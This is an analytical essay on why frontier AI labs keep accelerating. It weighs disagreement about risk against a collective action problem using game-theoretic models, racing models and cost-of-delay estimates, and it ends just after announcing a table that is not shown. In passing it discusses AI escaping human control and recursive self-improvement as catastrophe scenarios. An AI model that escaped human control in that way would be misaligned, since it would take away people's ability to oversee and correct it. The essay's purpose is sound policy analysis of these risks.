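# Why AI development has not slowed: disagreement about risk or a collective action problem

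## What it means to ask why AI development has not slowed

A small number of companies, known as frontier developers or labs, train the world's most capable AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States and several competitors in China. Many of these companies' leaders and employees have said publicly that advanced AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. The companies have nonetheless kept speeding up its development. Researchers, journalists and politicians disagree about why. Some think the people in charge do not want a slowdown, meaning any deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier AI development. Others think most of them would welcome one but none dares to slow down first.

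In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. (Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards; monitoring means watching how it reasons and acts.) In the same essay, he explained that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little human involvement, because he believes no other course would keep the company at the frontier. But he did not think a great acceleration was the right choice for the research community as a whole. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was running more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025.

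Anthropic is in a similar position. Its *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, disclosed that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code its staff merged. It also warned that full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of humans losing control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

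The puzzle would be smaller if everyone thought building such systems was self-destructive. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) argued that people have no economic incentive to build machines that bring their makers large net costs, and that a superintelligence very likely to destroy the world is such a machine. Someone who fears a catastrophe and builds anyway must therefore think that the gamble is worth taking or that others will take it regardless.

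### The public calls for restraint

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. That May the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). In October 2025 a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on superintelligence, AI vastly more capable than humans (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown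 in case one becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026).

These calls had different purposes, and a signature on one implies little about the others. A Center for AI Safety newsletter described the extinction statement as an attempt to establish a consensus about risk and the pause letter as a demand for a specific policy on a clear timetable. In the year Altman signed the extinction statement, he, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop the creation of superintelligence. They argued that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. Even a sincere warning about extinction is therefore weak evidence that the person giving it wants to slow AI development.

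### Two explanations and a test

The first explanation is that the main actors do not think a slowdown is worthwhile. They would rather everyone carried on than everyone slowed down, even if they accept that AI is dangerous. They may expect safety research to keep up, or care more about the medical and economic gains that a delay would postpone. They may believe that delay is itself dangerous. Pachocki, for example, thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences against other AI. Or they may expect most of the harm to fall on other people. "Disagreement about risk" is a convenient label for all of these positions, though some are disagreements about values or about who bears the harm.

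The second explanation is that the actors face a collective action problem, in which each follows its own interest and helps produce a result that all of them like less than one they could reach together. Each actor would prefer that everyone slow down, but it will not slow down alone, because it would lose its position while its rivals built the dangerous systems anyway.

To tell the two explanations apart, we can ask whether an actor would slow down if it knew that every serious rival would verifiably do the same. The answer is the actor's conditional preference. A "no" points to disagreement about risk, and a "yes, but not alone" points to a collective action problem. Anthropic gave the second answer in June 2026, when it said that a worldwide slowdown would probably be good but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped (TechCentral.ie, *Anthropic calls for pause of global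 AI development*, 2026). Some actors may answer "yes, even alone", at least for a short time. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

In the question, a "serious rival" is anyone who could take the lead, so a company's serious rivals include foreign competitors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's own condition, which was agreement among several well-resourced labs in several countries. "Verifiably" means that a promise alone is not enough. The 2023 pause letter already included both conditions, as it called for a pause that was public and verifiable and included all key actors. Nobody met those conditions, so the fact that the labs did not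 pause then is weak evidence about whether they would prefer to pause if the conditions were met.

The same reasoning limits what a popular retort can show. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes a critic of the July 2026 letter who wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." A lab could stop, but declining to stop alone shows only that it prefers racing to stopping alone, which is true whether the cause is disagreement about risk or a collective action problem.

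Asking the labs is an unreliable test because, when a joint slowdown looks remote, a company can say yes and appear responsible without giving anything up. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not consider Anthropic's call genuine and believed that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Axios quoted Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accusing technology companies generally of announcing one position and paying lobbyists to pursue the opposite. Neither objection proves that the stated preference is false, but both are reasons to look at choices that could require a company to give something up, such as its position on an actual bill.

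### Which slowdown, and who answers

The answer to the test can depend on which kind of slowdown is proposed. Grace used "slowdown" to cover three things: slower AI progress in general, a shift of effort from riskier to safer work, and a halt to particular kinds of work until people can be confident they are safe. Proposals also differ in how long the slowdown would last and what would end it.

A ban, which has no set end, is the most demanding. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* comes close, since it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. One supporter, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, instead described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists,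 Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Whether it would amount to a ban in practice depends on how soon researchers could reach that consensus, and a developer who thinks they never will has much more to lose by agreeing than one who expects it soon.

A pause is a temporary stop. The 2023 proposal covered only the largest models. Other AI research and products already on the market could continue, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). A developer might refuse a permanent ban because it would forfeit the benefits of advanced AI, but still accept a pause of a year or two for safety research. It might also refuse the pause if it thought that a year or two would achieve nothing.

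Pacing, or adjusting speed to the state of safeguards, can be milder still. Amodei has proposed a series of possible international agreements, from bans on a few plainly dangerous uses to a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported his view that moving from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said that even under the negotiated slowdown he favours, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

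The least demanding proposal is to prepare the option of slowing later. Dean Ball objected to the 2025 statement because it lacked any detail on how to carry out a moratorium. In July 2026, by then at OpenAI, he signed the employees' letter requesting only the means to slow, which is consistent with his earlier objection. In June 2026, OpenAI asked for the ability to slow frontier development when needed and, in the same post, set itself the goal of building an automated AI researcher. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* called the combination awkward. It is awkward but not strictly inconsistent, because a company can want the ability to slow without wanting to use it yet. Support for the option is therefore weak evidence of support for a pause.

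The answer also depends on who gives it, and employees disagree among themselves. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, collects comments from signatories at OpenAI, one of whom thought an indefinite ban might soon become urgent while another opposed stopping at all. An employee can also act alone more easily than a company can. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 because he did not want to contribute to the race, but his departure did not stop it.

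Chief executives, who have more power, also disagree. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all said that month that development needed to slow. In November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and proposed shared limits so that cautious labs would not fall behind. They did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would follow a breach, so their proposal does not explain what "verifiably" in the test would mean. Meta is divided internally. Its chief scientist signed the July letter on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival labs for their talk of "doom" and described tight control of AI as "abandoning our values".

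Investors may oppose a joint slowdown that a lab's own leaders would accept. It would protect the lab from losing ground to its competitors, but shareholders would still face delayed revenue across the whole industry. The sums are large, since roughly 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

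Government officials also take different positions. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States could not pause because China would not. Taken literally, this is a reason against slowing alone, and it leaves open what the United States would do if China agreed. A few days earlier, the legislators behind three state AI safety laws had written a letter urging the labs to coordinate their pace (New York State Assembly, 2026).

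### Three games that produce the same race

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the two explanations more exact. A player's payoff is how much it values an outcome, counting everything it cares about, including safety as well as profit. A dominant strategy gives a player a better payoff than any alternative, whatever the other players do. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice, though the outcome can still be bad for all of them.

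Suppose two developers can each either race or hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer most wants to race while the other holds back. Its second choice is for both to hold back, its third is for both to race, and its last is to hold back while the other races. Racing is the dominant strategy because it gives a developer the lead if its rival holds back and keeps it from falling behind if its rival races. Both developers therefore race, although both would have preferred to hold back together.

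The stag hunt is named for two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. In the AI version, each developer most prefers that both hold back. It prefers this even to racing ahead of a restrained rival, because a lead is not worth the danger of building the system. The worst outcome for a developer is to hold back while the other races. Neither choice is dominant, because the better one depends on what the rival will do. There are two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. Two developers can be stuck racing merely because each expects the other to race.

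In the game called deadlock, each developer prefers a race to joint restraint. Racing is each developer's best choice whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but in deadlock there is no agreement that both would prefer to racing.

| Outcome for one developer | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | Second best | Best | Third best |
| It races, the rival holds back | Best | Second best | Best |
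| Both race | Third best | Third best | Second best |
| It holds back, the rival races | Worst | Worst | Worst |
| Equilibrium | Both race | Both hold back, or both race | Both race |

Deadlock corresponds to disagreement about risk, and the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are two forms of the collective action problem. An observer who saw only that both developers were racing could not tell which game they were in.

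The conditional-preference test has to ask about a joint arrangement, in which the rival holds back only as long as the developer does and each can check on the other. This is because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would race if it were certain that its rival would hold back regardless. Developers in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt would accept the joint arrangement, but developers in deadlock would not. Asking whether the developer would break the agreement if nobody could notice distinguishes the first two, because it would in a prisoner's dilemma but not in a stag hunt.

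Axios called the labs' situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, arguing that everyone might be safer slowing together but any lab or country that slowed alone would risk defeat. Both conditions also hold in a stag hunt. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma only if a lab would want to race even after its rivals had stopped, and the article offers no evidence on that. Grace had warned against assuming that coordination must look like a prisoner's dilemma. She noted that countries barely pursue human cloning, even though it might make them more competitive and, as far as she knew, they had not explicitly coordinated.

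Developers may not all be playing the same game. A developer's ranking of the outcomes depends on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is, and estimates of that likelihood vary widely. Suppose one capable lab has deadlock preferences and all the others have stag hunt preferences. That lab will race whatever the others do. The others will then race too, because their worst outcome is holding back while another lab races. Every lab would race even though a survey of the industry would find a large majority in favour of a joint slowdown.

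## The case that competition blocks a slowdown most would want

Some people think most AI developers would accept a joint slowdown but that competition prevents one. They need not regard AI companies as reckless. They start with the ordinary reasons a company has for making safe products, then consider what happens to those reasons when several companies want to be first.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made this argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while all three worked at OpenAI. They counted development as responsible if most people would tolerate the risk of harm and the evidence for that risk estimate was also acceptable. Responsible development takes testing and a willingness to delay a release or abandon a project, so it can require a slowdown.

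A company normally has several reasons not to sell a dangerous product. Customers leave or offer less, its reputation suffers, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. Its staff and owners may also not want to hurt people. Askell and colleagues thought that all these reasons applied to AI companies, but more weakly than in other industries. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and the developer may not know either. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product rather than on the company, which makes it a negative externality. And since a company can pay out no more than it owns, the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter it from risking the largest disasters.

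Competition weakens these incentives further. Suppose the first company to build a new kind of system gets the largest reward, the second a smaller one, and so on. A company that moves money and time from safety to speed improves its expected place and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to do the same. Once they all have, their places in the race are roughly unchanged, but their systems are riskier. Askell and colleagues argued that the cuts could continue until winning was barely worth it. Drug companies also gain from being early but do not race in this way. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible reason was that regulation, liability and market pressure make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. If so, weak rules as well as competition cause a race to cut safety.

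In their terms, a company cooperates when it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety. It can go on competing in everything else. They named five conditions that make a company likelier to cooperate:

- It is confident that the others will cooperate.
- It expects a large gain if everyone cooperates.
- It would lose little by cooperating if the others did not.
- It would gain little by cutting safety while the others cooperated.
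- It expects a bad result if nobody cooperates.

Companies that trust each other may still not cooperate on safety. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, each company gains by cheating even if it expects the others to cooperate, unless a fine, a lawsuit or a loss of customers changes the payoffs. Cooperation is easier when the companies deal with each other repeatedly, because one that cheats today can expect retaliation later. A close race makes cooperation harder, since a small cut in safety is then more likely to decide who wins.

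The argument also depends on there being a real advantage in going first, which Askell and colleagues did not take for granted. A company that enters late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and they cited authors who think these benefits often outweigh those of leading. They presented their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios and left open whether AI development would become a collective action problem at all.

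### Counting only the risk a company adds

The risk of extinction raises a difficulty that ordinary product safety does not, because the developers would die along with everyone else. Matthew Barnett, who thinks that labs race because they estimate the risks and benefits differently, made this point in 2025 in the comments on *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, a forum essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most mental work. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on AI races since at least 2013, replied that a developer with dangerous rivals weighs only the risk it would add to what its rivals already pose, rather than the whole risk to the world.

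Suppose a company's rivals would create a 10% risk of catastrophe without it, and its joining the race would raise the risk to 10.5%. The company values a future without catastrophe at 100 if it joins and at 80 if it stays out and fails, and it values a catastrophe at 0. Staying out is then worth 90% of 80, or 72, and joining is worth 89.5% of 100, or 89.5. The company joins, even though it counts its own destruction in full. It would still join if it valued a catastrophe-free future in which it failed at 99, because 90% of 99 is 89.1.

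Now suppose 21 such companies each add half a point of risk, with no risk if none of them builds the system. Each company expects 89.5 from the race. A joint halt might be worth 95 to each, since the benefits of AI would arrive late but no company would lose out to another. All 21 would therefore prefer the halt, yet none would stop alone.

Half a percentage point of added risk per company may be too low, because only a handful of companies actually work at the frontier. If five equal companies produced the same total risk, each would add 2.1 percentage points, and would join only if failure meant losing more than about 2.3 of its 100 points. An executive thinking about bankruptcy would probably still join, but one who thought of the added risk as a chance of their own family dying might not.

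These small increases in risk can also build on one another. When one lab takes a little more risk to get ahead, its rivals treat the new level as given, and their own next increase looks minor beside it. Shulman thought labs could reach very high levels of risk this way, even by their own estimates.

Shulman gave two reasons why companies care about being slightly ahead. The first is survival, since a lab whose models are a few months behind may sell access to them at a loss while its competitors earn margins of 50%. The second is power. Elon Musk, for example, helped found and fund OpenAI partly because he feared what Google's leaders would do with AGI. A leader who thinks the other labs are more dangerous may even conclude that joining the race makes the world safer, and so see no safety reason to hold back. Shulman warned that self-serving bias contributes to such beliefs.

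This explanation of the race also depends on a claim in his reply about what leaders would want if commercial and geopolitical competition allowed it. He thought most AI company leaders who really expect to create AGI or superintelligence would then want a year or two for safety testing and engineering as they approached it. He expected future American and Chinese governments to want the same if they saw evidence of AI systems misbehaving. But he did not think most companies or governments would want an indefinite ban, even those whose leaders put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. He also thought most heads of the largest cloud computing companies did not believe in AGI at all and saw AI purely as a business. The slowdown that "most would want" is therefore a limited pause near the point of greatest danger, and "most" refers to the leaders who take that danger seriously. This is one well-informed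 observer's judgement, so it needs checking against what those leaders say and do.

### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already put a version of this reasoning into mathematics. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds its AI first. The outcome depends mostly on skill when μ is high and on willingness to cut corners when μ is low.

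The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever wins. Here e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The amount of safety a team will give up is easiest to work out when there are n teams and none of them knows any team's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety level, s, by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, rather than letting a rival win, is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ from the cut. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. If μ/(en) is 1 or more, the teams choose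 complete safety. Otherwise they cut safety until the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), and the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

The number of teams matters because of that 1/n. A team with many rivals seldom wins, so it seldom suffers from its own lack of precautions, while the gain from cutting them stays the same. The table applies the model's formulas to a few cases in which μ is 2.

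| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams in their model are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, including their own, because they cannot tell when cutting precautions would decide the race. If all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but a close second forces it to cut its precautions to stay ahead. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, so a narrow lead leaves almost no safety. This complicates any plan that asks labs to reveal their progress to one another, though secrecy can also damage the trust that an agreement needs.

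There are exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability, only the weak teams skimp on safety. Adding teams then lowers the risk if skill matters enough, because a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals. And when skill and enmity both matter little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

Every team in the model would do better if all of them took full precautions. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and expects a payoff of 0.25. Under a binding agreement to be completely safe, each would expect 0.5. But this shared preference follows from Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions that the only downside of precautions is a lower chance of winning, that nobody benefits from having AI sooner, and that no team can decline to build it. The model therefore explains how teams that would all prefer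 safety can end up without it, but it is not evidence that real developers have that preference.

### Two countries and one first prize

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, presents a simpler model with countries as the players. Each of two countries chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI, and it gets a payoff of A while the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the catastrophic risks of hurried development.

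For illustration, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 20%. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 80%, which is worth 0.3 × (100 − 20), or 24. The next table shows each outcome's expected payoff for a low and a high value of c.

| Outcome for one country | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the baseline pace | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 74 | 54 |
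| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 26 | 6 |

When c is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. When c is 30, neither wants to be the first to accelerate. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and it has the same ranking of outcomes as the stag hunt. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a coordination game if it is less than c.

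In both columns, a country whose rival has accelerated gains 24 by following. The gain is the same however large c is, because the rival's acceleration has already imposed the whole cost on both countries and the second country's adds nothing to it. This is the incremental-risk argument with an increment of zero. Abraham and colleagues listed the zero increment among the assumptions that later work could change. In the example, if the second country's acceleration added more than 24 to its own expected cost, it would do better to stay at the baseline pace.

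They also considered countries that choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. In one version, each country fixes its pace at the start, and each round without AGI brings a smaller return from ordinary progress in AI. A country may then stay at the baseline pace if that brings higher returns in those rounds than accelerating alone. With the figures above and c at 10, the returns must be higher by about 1.6 per round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and by 14 if the chance is 50%. Restraint is therefore hardest to sustain when AGI is close, which is when Shulman expected the leaders to want their year or two.

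Abraham and colleagues concluded that the incentives will keep favouring acceleration until the United States and China share an understanding of the risks and have ways to check on each other. In the model, both countries have the same payoffs and the same view of the danger, so it does not cover a race between a government that is worried and one that is not.

### A general theory of regretted races

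The most sweeping version of the view puts AI in the same class as overgrazed pastures and the failure of working hours to fall as fast as productivity has risen. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper revised in November 2026, gives five conditions for what it calls a structural tragedy:

- Several independent actors each control their own choices.
- Each can either show restraint or seek an advantage, and seeking an advantage harms the others.
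- Each does better by seeking an advantage, whatever the others do.
- All of them would prefer universal restraint to a universal contest.
- Something makes an agreement hard to enforce, such as the lack of any common authority.

The mathematical argument rests on the third and fourth conditions, which together describe a prisoner's dilemma with any number of players. Dasdan used a computer to check the proof that a universal contest is the only equilibrium when this game is played once. Earlier versions also treated the contest's persistence as proven, but the revision makes it a hypothesis, because actors who meet repeatedly can sometimes sustain restraint by threatening to return to the contest. That works only if they care enough about the future and are likely enough to catch a cheat.

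The proof does not show that AI development meets the conditions. In a table of cases, Dasdan describes the private incentive to accelerate AI as "Argued, not derived", and adds that AI may be an assurance problem, as in a stag hunt. The paper also scores ten problems on a "Tragedy Index", giving AI 3,981 and climate change, bank runs and nuclear rivalry 1,000 each. These scores combine Dasdan's own ratings, so they express a judgement about AI without adding evidence for it.

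Dasdan also considers an objection to the fourth condition. A developer that expects to win might prefer the race to any agreement, and would then have nothing to regret. Dasdan gives three replies. First, an AI disaster would strike the winner as well as the losers. Second, no developer can be sure of winning. Third, a lead may not last, as was suggested in early 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that rivalled those of the leading labs. The first reply works only if the danger outweighs the prize and the people in charge take that danger into account. Dasdan calls the second assumption the more tenuous.

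### When the winner suffers too

A race can occur even if a catastrophe would hurt the winner. Armstrong and colleagues gave a winner that causes a disaster a payoff of zero, and Abraham and colleagues subtracted c from both countries' payoffs, yet both models produce races. In both, the race depends on the gap between winning and losing. Teams in the Armstrong model take full precautions when there is no enmity between them, and neither country in the Abraham model gains by accelerating first if A equals B. An agreement to share the benefits of AGI could therefore weaken the race even if it did not make the technology safer.

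A larger shared catastrophe makes a joint slowdown more attractive, as this view requires, but it also makes racing ahead of restrained rivals less attractive. In the two-country example, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only while c is below 24, and above that it is a stag hunt.

Dasdan's argument requires both that a lab would accelerate even if its rivals held back and that everyone would prefer restraint. Dasdan supports the first claim by pointing to the enormous prize for being first, and the second by suggesting that winning may be worth less than nothing. Both claims can be true only if the danger is in a middle range, large enough to make a race that everyone joins worse than restraint by all, but too small to deter a lab that could race alone. Neither Dasdan nor Abraham and colleagues estimate the real payoffs, so their work does not show whether the danger is in that range.

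The result also depends on the assumption that speed has no value of its own. Suppose that in the two-country example c is still 10, but acceleration by either country brings AGI sooner, and each country values getting AGI's medical and economic benefits earlier at 15. Mutual acceleration is then worth 65 to each country, while mutual restraint is still worth only 60. The game becomes a deadlock, and neither country would want an agreement to slow down, even one it could perfectly verify.

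## The case that the main actors do not want a slowdown

Matthew Barnett thinks AI is advancing quickly mainly because the people building it believe its benefits justify its risks. In his 2025 comments on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, he disputed the essay's claim that the race is a coordination problem.

Barnett began with economist Chad Jones's model, in which a single planner decides on society's behalf how far to push AI. More AI raises both economic growth and the chance of extinction, and the planner stops when further growth is no longer worth the added risk. Barnett thought real labs faced much the same choice, because they cannot push the harm of extinction onto outsiders as a factory can with its waste. The main benefits, higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would also reach people everywhere, whichever lab came first. In this explanation, which Barnett called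 "epistemic, not game-theoretic", labs choose different speeds because they disagree about how much growth matters and how steeply the risk rises.

Jones's model has only one decision-maker, so it cannot show whether several would end up in a race they regret. In his exchange with Shulman, Barnett conceded that competition leads labs to take more risk than they otherwise would. But he doubted that it made AI development much faster than the best pace for society, because developers bear much of the risk and receive much of the benefit themselves, and because tariffs, export controls and regulation already slow it down. A politician who wins a restriction gets the credit for it, while the harm from slower progress is spread across the whole world.

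Barnett also argued that if labs wanted collective restraint but felt forced to compete, they would lobby for measures to slow everyone down while still going as fast as they could. He knew of no such lobbying in 2025 and took this as a sign that labs might not want much slower development. Some lab leaders have since spoken in favour of restraint. Axios quoted Altman saying on a podcast in July 2026 that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", though this falls short of lobbying.

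A lab's lobbying can be a misleading sign of whether it wants a slowdown. A lab that fears Chinese competitors has little reason to lobby for a law that binds only American companies, even if it would welcome a worldwide one. Another may lobby for restrictions because they would hurt its smaller rivals.

### Bearing part of a risk

Extinction would kill a developer's staff along with about eight billion other people, but a developer that counts only its own losses ignores everyone else's. Judging by how much people want to be paid to accept small risks of death, a typical person values their own life at about $10 million. Suppose a company with 10,000 staff, worth $1 trillion, is considering a step that would add one percentage point to the risk of extinction. The added risk costs its staff $1 billion and its shareholders $10 billion, so the step pays if it raises the company's value by a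 little over 1%. At the same $10 million per life, the cost to the rest of the world is about $800 trillion.

Barnett could reply that outsiders also benefit, because a company captures only some of the value it creates. The step might then be good for the world as well as for the company. But for that to be true, it would have to be worth about $100,000 to the average person on Earth, and the company can profit even if it is worth less. Barnett's point about shared danger gives developers a reason to avoid very large risks, but it does not show that they would stop at the level of risk that is best for everyone.

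His point about existing restrictions has a similar weakness. Export controls on AI chips may slow worldwide progress a little, but a government can also use them to hold back a rival while its own companies carry on. Wanting to win the race explains the controls as well as wanting to slow it does.

Barnett's view that the current pace is about right, or even too slow, could still be correct if the danger is small enough or the benefits are large enough. People who oppose a slowdown usually rely on one or more of three claims: that a catastrophe is very unlikely, that delay would sacrifice too many lives and too much growth, or that a slowdown would not make AI safer. Someone can hold any one of these claims and reject the others.

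### How likely a catastrophe is

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded AMI Labs, has "zero concerns" about human extinction, as Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). He gave his reasons in Seoul later that October, as 박 reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026). He said that today's AI mostly reproduces existing knowledge outside mathematics and software, and that developers can adjust it so that it doesn't give dangerous answers. He also said that no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over, because AI improves gradually and in many fields. He thought that developing AI under suitable safety standards was safer than building jet aircraft.

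His exception for mathematics and software is large, because AI research consists mostly of those two things and a system would need both skills for recursive self-improvement. The comparison with jets also assumes that adequate standards exist, and Pachocki's warning about alignment and monitoring is a reason to doubt that they do.

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, said in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026) that superintelligence was a science-fiction term and that letting such talk dominate public debate was very harmful. He described many of the worried employees in Silicon Valley as naive 25-year-olds who had never engineered real products. That may be fair to some of them, but OpenAI's chief scientist does not fit the description.

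Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more detailed case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They treated AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. Such technologies change the world slowly because companies must first build products around them, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor warned that drastic measures meant to stop an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

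In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI as a normal technology on jobs and growth but not on safety, because AI models develop dangerous abilities that even their makers do not foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, since an attacker can use a new capability at once. Another critic, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argued that their essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

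Narayanan and Kapoor presented their forecast as the median outcome and gave no probabilities for it. A reader could agree that it is the most likely future and still think there is a 10% chance of something far worse, and the argument over a slowdown is largely about that kind of risk.

A developer who shares LeCun's view has deadlock preferences, since it sees nothing to gain from joint restraint. But LeCun, Jordan, Narayanan and Kapoor do not run the leading labs, so their opinions explain the race only to the extent that executives and officials share them. Shulman thought that most heads of the largest cloud companies did not believe in AGI. Amodei clearly does not share LeCun's view, so if he opposes a long ban, it must be for a different reason. In 2023 he put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25% (quoted in *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*).

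### What a delay would cost

One reason not to want a slowdown could be the number of people who would die while waiting for AI's benefits. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, expects advanced AI to bring rapid medical progress and great prosperity to billions of people alive today. He would accept a one-year delay if it lowered the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point.

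If AI could prevent nearly all deaths, each year of delay would mean about 62 million deaths (170,000 a day), or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. That equals the expected deaths from 0.8 percentage points of extinction risk. By this measure, someone who puts the risk at 10% should accept a two-year pause if it would bring the risk below about 8.4%. But the same person should reject any delay longer than about 13 years, even one that removed the risk completely, because more people would die during the delay than it could be expected to save.

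These limits depend heavily on how much AI would improve medicine. If AI could prevent only a tenth of deaths, the 13 years would become about 130. The limits also leave out AI's other benefits, which would make delay more harmful, and people not yet born, whose interests could make it far more worthwhile.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out this kind of reasoning in more detail. The paper surprised many of Nick Bostrom's readers, because he is a philosopher whose earlier work helped establish the study of extinction risk. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. If people now have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 with superintelligence, then launching it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If it would add only 20 years, the limit falls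 to 33%.

Those figures compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom then assumed that safety research reduces the risk over time. In his simplest model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. The table applies his formula to several cases.

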